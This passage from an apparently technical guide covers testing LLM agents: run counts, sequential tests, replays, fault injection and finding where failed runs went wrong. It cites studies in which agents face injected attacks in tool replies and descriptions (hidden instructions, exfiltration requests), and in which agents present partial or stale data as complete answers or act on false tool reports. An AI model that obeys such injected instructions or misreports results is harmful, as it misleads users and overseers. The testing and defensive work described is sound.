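The figure of 91 applies if the team wants to know how the agent will handle requests in general, but it is too low for some comparisons between versions. Suppose two versions, with pass rates of 90% and 85%, each get 500 runs spread across 50 tasks. If the versions are tested on different tasks, the margin of error on their difference is about ±9.6 points. If they share the tasks and the update lowers every task's pass rate by the same amount, the differences in task difficulty cancel out and the margin is about ±2.9 points. Most updates probably fall between these cases, because they make the agent worse at some kinds of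 request and don't affect others.

Bjarnason and colleagues also hold the tasks fixed. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine rounds of the 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs, per agent, and that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 rounds. Their method counts only the variation between rounds, so it shows which agent is better on those 500 tasks, not which is better at software repair in general.

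### Is a rare harm absent?

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 independent runs without paying the wrong customer. If the true rate of that mistake is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A shop with 100,000 requests a month could still make up to about 1,000 wrong payments each month.

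Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one wrong payment occurs in 300 runs, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Repeated tasks weaken the bound here too. If the 300 runs are six repeats of 50 tasks, and the mistake depends entirely on the kind of request, the team has tested only 50 independent cases and the bound is about 6%. A grader that catches only half of wrong payments doubles the 1% bound to 2%. Tests on ordinary requests, however many, can't bound how often the agent fails when customers try to trick it.

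Aviation and nuclear power aim for much lower error rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show that an agent comes close to this rate, so the shop needs a control outside the model to guard against the agent's worst mistakes. For example, the payment service could reject refunds on old orders. A small release to real customers adds runs, but it exposes those customers to these mistakes.

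### Stopping a test early

Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A sequential test can reduce this cost by letting the team stop testing once the evidence is strong enough.

Bhardwaj adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. Suppose the team wants to decide whether its agent still passes 90% of runs or has dropped to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. It starts a running total at zero and updates the total after every run:

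- after a pass, add ln(0.80/0.90), which is −0.118;
- after a failure, add ln(0.20/0.10), which is +0.693;
- accept the agent if the total reaches ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25;
- reject it if the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or +2.89.

Twenty passes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and five failures in a row are enough to reject it. By Wald's formula, the test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% case, which doesn't follow from the formula.) If the true rate is 85%, the average is closer to 80 and some tests run much longer, so a team should set a maximum number of runs and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it. The runs still have to be independent, because ten repeats of one easy task at the start could end the test too soon.

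Stopping early is a mistake when the team uses an ordinary significance test. If the team tests for a difference after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as it finds a significant one, the overall chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%, because each check adds another opportunity for error. A simple correction is to require significance at the 0.5% level at each of the ten checks, though a sequential test needs fewer runs.

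Testing many scenarios separately also makes false alarms more likely. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% even if nothing has changed. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next smallest with 0.05/49, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

*AgentAssay* makes bigger claims for another method, which summarises each trajectory as a set of numbers and compares these between versions. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86% of changes in behaviour where pass rates detected none. But a change in behaviour isn't always a decline. For example, an agent may start reading the policy before the order without performing any worse. The 7,605 runs also cost only $227, or about three cents each, so they are weak evidence about long and expensive tasks. In August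 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* concluded that no comprehensive framework yet exists for managing this kind of variation across models, tools, memory and environments.

### When the computer changes the score

All of these calculations assume that the two versions are tested under the same conditions, an assumption that can easily fail. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), one Claude model in one harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits, with nothing else changed. The gap between leading models is often smaller than that.

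Part of the difference came from crashes. Under strict limits, the system stopped any task that exceeded its resource allowance, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance reduced this to 2.1% but didn't change the score significantly, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources made the tasks easier. In a statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages, which worked with plenty of memory and crashed without it. Other models wrote the calculation themselves and needed far less memory.

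The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below three points unless the test configurations are known to match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on the model's servers, but they did not measure this formally.

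More runs do not remove error caused by differences in test conditions. If the old refund agent ran on a quiet Sunday and the new one on a busy Monday with less memory, 680 runs of each would give a precise estimate of the combined effect of the new version and the changed conditions, not of the new version alone. The team should run both versions on the same machines with the same limits, alternate between them, and spread the runs over several days.

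## Testing single steps and testing with faults put in on purpose

Comparing two versions of an agent can take hundreds of complete runs, and the results may still not show which step got worse. Testers can check smaller parts of the agent with fewer resources. They can also make tools fail on purpose, because a test in which every tool works shows little about how the agent handles tool failures.

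### Four layers of tests

| Layer | What runs for real | A fault it can reveal in the refund agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test of a tool | One tool | The order tool returns the wrong date for order 1041 | Bad choices by the model |
| Test of one decision | The model, for one step from a saved point | After the identity check, the agent opens the lamp's order | Trouble that builds up over several steps |
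| Replay of a whole run | The harness, and any other parts the team chooses | A new version of the harness drops the order number from the context | Anything that depends on replies missing from the recording |
| Full run in a realistic environment | Everything | The payment service responds slowly and the agent pays twice | Rare events, and often the step at fault |

Tools are ordinary programs, so teams can test them like other software, without calling a model. Kohl and colleagues suggest checking, for example, that one user can't read another's stored memory, that a search handles empty or very long queries, and that a newly added document appears in the results.

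To test one decision, the team saves the state after step 2, when the refund agent has matched the customer's code and knows about both orders. It then asks the model for the next action 50 times. The correct action is to open order 1041. This takes 50 model calls, while 50 full runs of six steps would take at least 300. If the agent opens the lamp's order in six of the 50 attempts, the team has found a weak step directly.

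All 50 attempts concern one customer, though, so the team needs saved points from many requests. The saved history also comes from an older version of the agent, and a new version might never have reached that point or might have written something different on the way.

A replay that uses recorded replies from both the model and the tools needs no model calls and costs less than testing one live decision. A replay that uses recorded tool replies but runs the model live needs about as many model calls as a full run.

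Kohl and colleagues arrange their tests as a pyramid, with many tests that use few resources at the bottom and a few full runs at the top. Each layer starts only if the one below it passes. They keep the full runs because tests of existing parts can't detect that the developers forgot to build a feature.

### Structural testing at BMW and Amazon Web Services

The framework by Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services combines recorded traces, fixed replies that stand in for the model's, and assertions, which automatically compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

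They first applied it to a prototype that helps drivers with their vehicles. In one test, a customer gives his name and a new phone number and asks the agent to update his data. The test passes if the agent looked up the customer and then called the update tool with the right customer number and phone number. It doesn't check the wording of the reply, so the team can translate the customer's message into another language without changing the assertions.

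A second test covers the model's behaviour later in a conversation. A script supplies the model's first few replies, including calls to read the vehicle's status and the customer's record. The real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the test checks that it lists the available appointments and books the right one. The test also checks that the agent read the vehicle's status, but the script made that call, so this check covers only the harness and the tool.

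The other case study is an agent that helps engineers find the cause of cloud outages. One test requires it to read a description of the system before it reads the error logs, because several services produce similar error messages. Another replaces the tools' output with logs of an invented fault, such as a changed network rule, and checks that the agent identifies the cause. This saves the team from building a broken cloud system for every test.

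The tests of the driver's assistant ran 135 of the 136 statements in its code. That figure covers only the ordinary code around the model, so it doesn't measure how many of the model's possible decisions the team tested. The developers found that the framework made failures easier to diagnose and tests cheaper to run, but Kohl and colleagues did not compare these developers with a team that worked without it.

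### Replaying an incident to test a repair

A replay that holds too much of the original run constant can't test anything useful. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. Developers can then replay some of these from the recording and run the rest live with new code.

They tested it on six invented incidents. In one, an agent bases the size of a refund on the order number, so it would refund $1,041 for the kettle instead of $80. The fix caps refunds in the payment tool. To test the cap, the replay supplies the model's recorded request and runs the new payment tool live. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. If the replay also supplied the payment tool's recorded reply, the new code would never run, and the test would fail whatever the developers had changed.

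Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. Tests that ran the tool live detected 51 of the changes, while tests that used recordings for everything detected none. Of the 141 changes that the live tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 affected only details that the tests ignored. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through.

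The 110 changes show the limit of a single recording. A test based on a $1,041 refund would still pass if somebody raised the cap from $100 to $1,000. The study is small. Its incidents have three steps, its models are simulated, and the researchers wrote the faults, repairs and tests together.

### When the agent makes a call that was not recorded

A recording contains replies only to the calls made in the original run. Suppose the team records the bad refund run, improves the agent's instructions and replays the run with a live model. At step 3, the agent now correctly opens order 1041, but the recording has only the lamp's order. Giving the agent the lamp's order would recreate the mistake that the new version avoided. The later replies wouldn't help either, because they come from a run in which the agent made the refund.

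An agent can depart from its recording even if nobody has changed the agent. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The comparison ignored the inputs to each tool, so exact matches may have been even rarer.

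Replay tools first have to decide whether a call matches the recording. Llama Stack, a framework for building applications with language models, looks up each reply by a code computed from the request. According to *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent*, Docker's tool standardises the random identifiers attached to tool calls before matching, since they would otherwise prevent a replay. Chawla and Koul's tool returns the third recorded reply to the third call of a given kind. It reports an error if the number of calls changes, but does not detect a change in their order.

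When an agent makes a call that doesn't match the recording, the simplest response is to stop the test run. In its "once" mode, VCR.py, a library that records web requests, raises an error for a new request if a recording already exists. This prevents a false pass, but it also stops runs in which the agent took a new but harmless route, and the team then has to make a new recording.

The alternative is to continue live. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes using strictly matched replies up to a chosen point and live calls after it. The team must also reset, isolate or restore the outside state, for the same reason that every test run needs a fresh environment.

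*VERSE* (2026) rebuilds the state by rerunning the agent's recorded commands and file edits, so every reply up to the chosen point comes from a real tool. This works only if the tools behave as they did before. Shen and colleagues could replay 70 of 94 coding runs exactly. The other 24 printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens. The researchers excluded these runs because continuing from a different state would test a different history.

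Teams also have to check which replies a replay tool replaces with recorded ones. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports an experiment in which a "mocked" replay used the model's recorded replies but sent the tool calls to the live environment, where one call tried to connect to the real server named in the recording. A refund agent replayed this way could pay the customer again. A later paper, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), reports that the replay tool now supplies recorded results for tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. Blocking network access during a replay would stop any tools it doesn't cover from reaching live servers.

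### Replays that match but hide a difference

A replay that looks exact may still not restore everything a later step depends on. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. Using the recorded settings, they reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results of 42 runs. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, they reproduced 68.

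Most of the difference was harmless. In 25 of the unsuccessful replays, the first mismatch was in the text about when a login token expired. When Liu and Lu let these replays continue, 24 ended with the correct database and test results. In four other replays, the printed output and test results matched, but the database did not.

One run with 20 logins passed every check under both methods, but the two replays differed. After each replay, Liu and Lu ran a program that logged out of the current session and then tried to create a playlist with the first login token. In one replay, each login had produced a different token, so the first token still worked. In the other, every login had produced the same token, so logging out cancelled it and the request failed.

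A tester who saw only the second result might blame the agent. So before testing from a restored point, a team should check that the database matches and that any logins and identity codes still work as they did in the original run.

### Faults that clear after one call

Fault injection means making a tool fail or return wrong data on purpose to see how the agent responds. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) does this by comparing up to three runs. The first records the agent with working tools. The second changes one tool reply, and an optional third repeats that fault after the developer has added a fix. Calls that match the recording receive the recorded reply, but once the agent takes a different route, later calls go to the live tools.

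The study covers 12 types of fault in three groups, with ten scenarios for each type:

- tool errors: a timeout, a server error, a refusal of permission or a renamed field;
- bad data: an outdated value, conflicting values, an answer to a different question or an empty result with no error;
- attacks: hidden instructions in a reply, hidden instructions in a tool's description, a planted false fact or an instruction to send user data elsewhere.

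An agent passes if it handles the fault properly, for instance by reporting a timeout and not inventing the missing result.

| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same scores in two harnesses) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

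Every agent did worst on bad data, which arrives without an error message. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented the old figure as current.

Mazumder and Lia then tried several remedies on the Llama agent. The table shows how many of the ten scenarios the agent passed with no remedy and with automatic retries.

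| Fault | No remedy | Automatic retry |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 |
| Outdated value | 4 | 3 |
| Conflicting values | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |

The retry works outside the model. It intercepts an error and calls the tool again before the agent sees the result. An outdated value doesn't produce an error, so nothing triggers a retry. None of the other remedies raised the score on outdated values above four.

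The perfect scores after a retry depend on the test's design, because each fault affects only one call and the next call always works. This is realistic for a brief timeout, but a real permission error usually persists until somebody changes the permissions. Retrying can also repeat a payment that has already gone through.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the Llama agent without a remedy passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 in this experiment. A score of four out of ten scenarios is compatible with a true success rate from about 17% to 69%.

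### Faults that persist, and incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, control whether a fault goes away. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files, databases and commands, along with a local web server. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on half of all retries. Six other faults, including denied permission, never clear, so the agent has to find another route or report that the data is unavailable.

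The researchers tested four agents on 30 tasks and planned a fault in 2,100 runs. They compared each final answer with the known correct one and classed it as correct, fabricated (wrong or unsupported) or an honest failure. The table shows five of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
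| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this kind of mistake, since the agent did not make up a number, but the answer would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

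The faults in the table affect different tasks and tools, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in which they changed the reply to the same call in three ways. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. The content of the reply mattered less for the smallest model, which fabricated answers in 37% of runs after partial data and 33% after a refusal.

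Telling the agents never to invent data reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults. But when a tool returned only part of the data, the rate went from 38% to 40%, because the instruction doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed anything is missing. If the tool also returned the total number of rows, the agent could notice that some were missing.

Testers also need to check that the fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. The partial-data fault was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the reply had only one row. The 38.3% rate includes these runs, so it may understate how often agents fail when data really is missing.

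### What the agent could have known

An agent that acts on false data may have ignored contradictory evidence, never looked for any, or had none available. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by recording when evidence against the data reached the agent and when the agent first used the data.

The study ran 1,191 tests with deliberate faults on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It included a fault only if the agent could have found the contradictory evidence in time with its normal tools. Each model also had to solve a task without the fault before being tested with it.

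In one type of fault, the airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves the reservation as it was. An agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. The main analysis covers 141 runs with this fault, and the agent relied on the false report in 101 of them:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the report | 17 |
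| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The overall failure rate is 72%, but the agent relied on the report despite having already seen evidence contradicting it in only the 17 runs in the first row. In the other 84, the agent had not checked in time. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had dropped the false claim by the end. The correction could still come too late if the agent had already made a payment or told the customer that the change was complete.

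In all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation to check the report before relying on it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not do so in any of its 30 runs.

Another fault put a trip's return date before its outbound date. Both dates were in the same tool reply, but the agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. Requiring the agents to look up more information would not fix this problem, since they already had what they needed to notice the contradiction.

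### A stale order date in the refund example

In this invented test, the order tool has a fault that attaches a date from an earlier lookup to a new order. The refund agent correctly opens order 1041 and sees the kettle and its $80 price. But the tool shows the date as 8 June, which is left over from the lamp lookup, so the order appears to be within the 30 days.

The team could run the test as follows:

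1. Run the kettle task several times without the fault and confirm that the agent correctly refuses the refund.
2. Restore the state after step 2 and let the agent continue with a live model and sandboxed tools.
3. When the agent opens order 1041, change the date in the reply to 8 June, leave 2 May in the database and log the change.
4. Check whether the agent pays, using the date in the database.
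5. If it pays, find the first action or message that relied on 8 June and look for contradictory evidence before it.

The meaning of a payment depends on what else the agent could see.

| Evidence of the true date | What a payment shows | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The account list from step 1 gave 2 May for order 1041 | The agent had the true date but relied on the false one | Have the harness compare the two dates |
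| A receipt tool would have shown 2 May, but the agent didn't use it before paying | The agent relied on one source when it could have checked another | Require a receipt check before a refund |
| No tool available to the agent gave the true date | A false date can lead to a wrong payment, but the agent had no way to know | Repair the order tool |

He and colleagues count evidence as contradictory only if its source is at least as authoritative as the one that supplied the false fact. If the customer mentions that she bought the kettle "in spring", that would not count, because a customer's memory is weaker evidence than the shop's own record.

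The team should also test what happens when the agent reads the order twice. If the fault affects only the first reading, the second will show 2 May and the agent can correct itself. If the fault persists, both readings will show 8 June and the date will seem confirmed, so the agent needs a separate source to detect the error.

In all three cases, a payment service that itself rejects refunds on old orders would prevent the payment. The team can test this fix by replaying the agent's recorded request to refund order 1041 against the new payment service, running live in a sandbox, without calling the model again.

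## Finding the step at which a failed run went wrong

A payment service that rejects refunds on old orders protects the shop's money, but the refund agent will keep opening the wrong order until somebody finds out why. Finding the cause requires a full record of the run. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's research agent missed information that was easy to find. Until the developers began recording its runs, they couldn't tell whether it was writing poor searches, choosing poor sources or using a faulty tool.

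### Symptom, origin and decisive step

A failure often becomes visible at a different step from the one that needs repair. Three different steps matter in this variant of the refund run.

| Step | What the agent does | Part in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's account and notes, without checking, that the kettle is her latest order | Origin: the earliest fault whose effects reach the failure |
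| 3 | Opens her latest order, 1058, and takes the lamp's date for the kettle's | Decisive step: correcting it prevents the failure |
| 5 | Refunds the kettle, which sets off an alarm for the 30-day rule | Symptom: the first visible sign of failure |

Removing the false note may not prevent the payment. Suppose this agent usually opens whichever order is at the top of the list, whatever its notes say. Without the note, it still opens the lamp's order in most re-runs. If the team makes the agent open order 1041 at step 3, the agent sees the date 2 May and refuses the refund.

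Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step through an imagined correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Under the definition, correcting a step also means correcting the actions after it. Read literally, the definition makes the first mistake decisive in almost every run, even if that mistake was harmless, because a run with no mistakes left should succeed.

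*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) instead considers how the run would unfold after the change. It calls a fault trivial if no replacement action leads to success, for example because a later fault would have made the run fail anyway. The decisive fault is the first one that isn't trivial. Since an agent can pass on one attempt and fail on another from the same starting point, in practice a team can look for the earliest step whose correction clearly raises the success rate.

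*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that about 43% of the failed runs it studied had no single step at which the run went wrong, and that these failures built up gradually.

### A procedure for one failed run

A team can investigate a failed run in four stages:

1. Rule out the harness and the grader.
2. Read backwards from the symptom.
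3. Find the first false belief.
4. Correct it and run the agent again several times from that point.

Checking the harness can be as simple as a text search, which is how Wang and colleagues found the 26 Magentic-One runs with content-filter crashes. After those crashes the harness supplied the answers, so studying the agents' decisions would not explain them. The team should also judge the outcome by hand, in case the grader rejected good work.

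The team reads the run backwards, asking which fact each action relied on and which step supplied it. The payment at step 5 relied on the conclusion that the order was within 30 days. That conclusion relied on the date from step 3, and the agent had opened that order in line with its note from step 1.

The most noticeable mistakes are often consequences of earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues had language models classify 6,967 mistakes from coding and computer-use runs. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repeats, were the largest group, but only 35% of them were new, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. Two models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (kappa of 0.64). In 84% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct by itself, so it is also a poor guide to where a run went wrong.

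To find the agent's first false statement, the team compares what the agent wrote at each step with what the databases contained at that moment. The team should judge each step by the information available to the agent at the time.

For the re-runs, the team restores the agent and its environment to the point just before the suspected step and changes as little as possible. Making the agent open order 1041 tests step 3. Telling the agent that no refund is due would probably save the run at any point before the payment, so that change would not show which step was at fault.

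### Why one successful re-run proves little

A failed run may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody has changed anything. Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of re-runs without a correction and 90% with an effective one. A useless correction would still appear to work in 40% of single re-runs. Five successes in a row are much better evidence, because they would occur 59% of the time with the effective correction and only 1% with the useless one.

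The team also needs re-runs without the correction, since it won't know the 40% success rate in advance. With ten re-runs of each kind, even nine successes with the correction and four without it narrowly miss the 5% significance level in Fisher's exact test.

These invented results are for the refund variant. The uncorrected agent does equally well from either starting point.

| Change | Correct refusals in ten re-runs |
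|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Remove the note from step 1 | 3 |
| Open order 1041 at step 3 | 9 |

Nine successes against one is very unlikely to be chance, so the team can treat step 3 as decisive. The team may still think that the note contributed, but three successes against one could easily be chance, so showing this would take many more re-runs.

A re-run that still fails doesn't rule out the suspected step, because the run may contain another fault. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a second, independent fault also led to the failure. The team may then have to correct both faults at once.

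### First results on Who&When

Finding faults by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, or roughly 27 minutes per run. Each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which the three then settled by discussion.

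The benchmark has two parts, which differ greatly in difficulty. The first contains 126 runs of at most ten steps, each by a team of agents that a program assembled for the question. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and lasted up to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the decisive step in three ways:

- all at once, by reading the whole run;
- step by step, stopping at the first step it judged to be a mistake;
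- by binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the run that contained the mistake.

Reading the whole run was the most accurate way to name the responsible agent, averaging 53.5%, but generally the least accurate way to find the step at which the run went wrong. Reading step by step was best for finding that step, but its accuracy averaged only 14.2%.

Knowing the right answer to the research question helped in some cases. On the program-assembled runs, it raised the accuracy of reading step by step from 15% to 26%. Without it, all three methods were less accurate on those runs than picking a step at random, which is right 19% of the time.

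### Arguing about a step, or running the task again

RAFFLES, a method from Zhu and colleagues, has a judge model name a step and explain why it is a mistake, why it is the earliest one that mattered, and why correcting it would have made the run succeed. Three other model calls each rate one of these explanations from 0 to 100, and a fixed rule checks that the named step matches the record. If the total is 350 or less out of 400, the judge receives the criticism and tries again, up to a set number of rounds.

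RAFFLES costs about 12 cents to analyze a nine-step run with Claude Sonnet 4. But it never runs the corrected version, so it does not test its claim that the correction would have worked. In about a fifth of the runs, it gave a wrong answer in every round.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes Famas, which re-runs the failed task and compares the trajectories. It adapts a method for finding bugs in ordinary software, in which engineers suspect the parts of a program that are active more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The re-runs take most of the computing time, and ranking the suspect steps usually takes less than a minute.

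The table compares these methods on the same two sets of runs. It gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step at which the run went wrong, without being given the right answer to the question.

| Method | Model | Program-assembled teams (126 runs) | Magentic-One (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 19% | 4% |
| All at once | GPT-4o | 14% | 4% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 15% | 9% |
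| Binary search | GPT-4o | 17% | 7% |
| RAFFLES, up to two repeats | Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 21% |
| RAFFLES, up to five repeats | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% | 28% |
| Famas | Qwen2.5-72B | 24% | 41% |

An earlier abstract of *RAFFLES* gives over 43% and over 20% for naming both the agent and the step.

Part of the gain over GPT-4o could come from the newer models, but the method also contributes. Claude Sonnet 4 found the faulty step in 29% of the program-assembled runs and 3% of the Magentic-One runs when it read each run once. RAFFLES, using the same model and up to two repeats, found it in 52% and 22%, respectively.

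RAFFLES did better on the short runs and Famas on the long ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* suggests that longer runs give the comparison more data. However, the two methods used different models, and the gap on Magentic-One is only eight runs (24 for Famas and 16 for RAFFLES), with overlapping 95% intervals of 30% to 54% and 18% to 40%.

An error's approximate location is easier to find than its exact step. On the Magentic-One runs, RAFFLES with Llama 3.3 70B came within five steps of the labeled step 48% of the time, compared with 45% for a single reading by the same model. Most of RAFFLES's advantage on these runs is therefore in choosing the exact step.

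Verdicts that are unreliable individually can still be useful when added up. When Zhang and colleagues did this for Magentic-One, all three of their methods attributed failures to the web-browsing agent most often, as the experts had. A team could use such a count to decide which part of its system to examine first. But this result covers a single system, and many of its failed runs also had the content-filter crashes. A method could still match the experts' label if it attributed an answer produced by the harness to the web-browsing agent.

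### Newer judges and longer runs

The judges in those tests date from 2024 and 2025. Rahman and colleagues tested newer ones on TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. A step counted as a mistake if the agent made a wrong decision given the evidence it had and that decision led away from any route to a solution. Two annotators worked independently, agreeing on the first mistake with a kappa of 0.73, and a third settled disagreements.

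The table shows how often each judge found the first mistake in a failed run.

| Judge | Code repair: exact step | Code repair: within three steps | Terminal tasks: exact step | Terminal tasks: within three steps | Biology data analysis: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 30% | 53% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 32% | 23% | 40% | 53% |
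| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 31% | 28% | 47% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 25% | 42% | 39% |

Every judge found the exact step in fewer than a third of the code-repair runs and fewer than a third of the terminal runs, both of which average about 30 steps. The biology runs average ten steps, and only 38 of them had failed. These scores are not comparable with those on Who&When, where judges look for the decisive step in a different set of runs.

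Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on code repair partly because it marked 68% of the failed runs as free of mistakes. GPT-5.5 did this for only 18% of them, but about 40% of the runs it marked as failed were correct.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is easier than locating it, but their detection scores support this less than they appear to. They measure detection with F1, which combines the share of failed runs that a judge catches with the share of the runs it flags that really failed. The best F1 was 88% on terminal tasks and 70% on code repair. A judge that called every run a failure would score 86% and 68%, because so many of the benchmark's runs had failed.

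The team also trained a small model, Scout, on human-labelled runs and reports that it locates the first mistake in a run better than the much larger judges. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks out of 89.

Finding every mistake in a run is harder than finding the step at which it went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labelled 841 errors in 148 runs of research and coding agents, an average of 5.7 per run. Models acting as judges had to identify the location and type of each error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Some of the records were too long for a model to read in full.

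### High scores without checking the run

A judge can find the step labelled as the error without understanding what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 benchmark runs of a text-game agent, each with one deliberately inserted error. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning ended at the error, because the program that resumed the run recorded no further reasoning. Always picking the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time.

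GPT-4.1 found the error in 59% of these runs. Small models trained on the labels found it in at least 99.7%, but Xu and Gao showed that these models relied on where the reasoning stopped. Adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered the trained models' accuracy by 31 to 99 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by four.

Errors inserted on purpose can also be easier to spot than natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-counting classifier that was given only one step at a time.

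| Method | Inserted errors (108 runs) | Natural failures (55 runs) | All (163 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |

The overall scores are identical, but the classifier would be a poor choice for diagnosing natural failures. The kind of task may explain part of the difference, since all the coding failures in this set had inserted errors. A team that selects a judge using runs with inserted errors should therefore also test it on natural failures from its own agent. Xu and Gao did not test Scout, which learned from natural failures and also worked on runs from biology, a field absent from its training.

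### Where the errors entered in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of each failure, whereas Who&When labels the decisive step. They examined 88 runs from Who&When and seven from MAD, another public collection. A Claude model read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the failure, along with any evidence against that diagnosis.

In the Who&When runs, the origin came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run's length. The origin matched the step that experts had labelled decisive in 40 of the 88 runs (45%). In 37 runs it came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption that the labelled step was based on.

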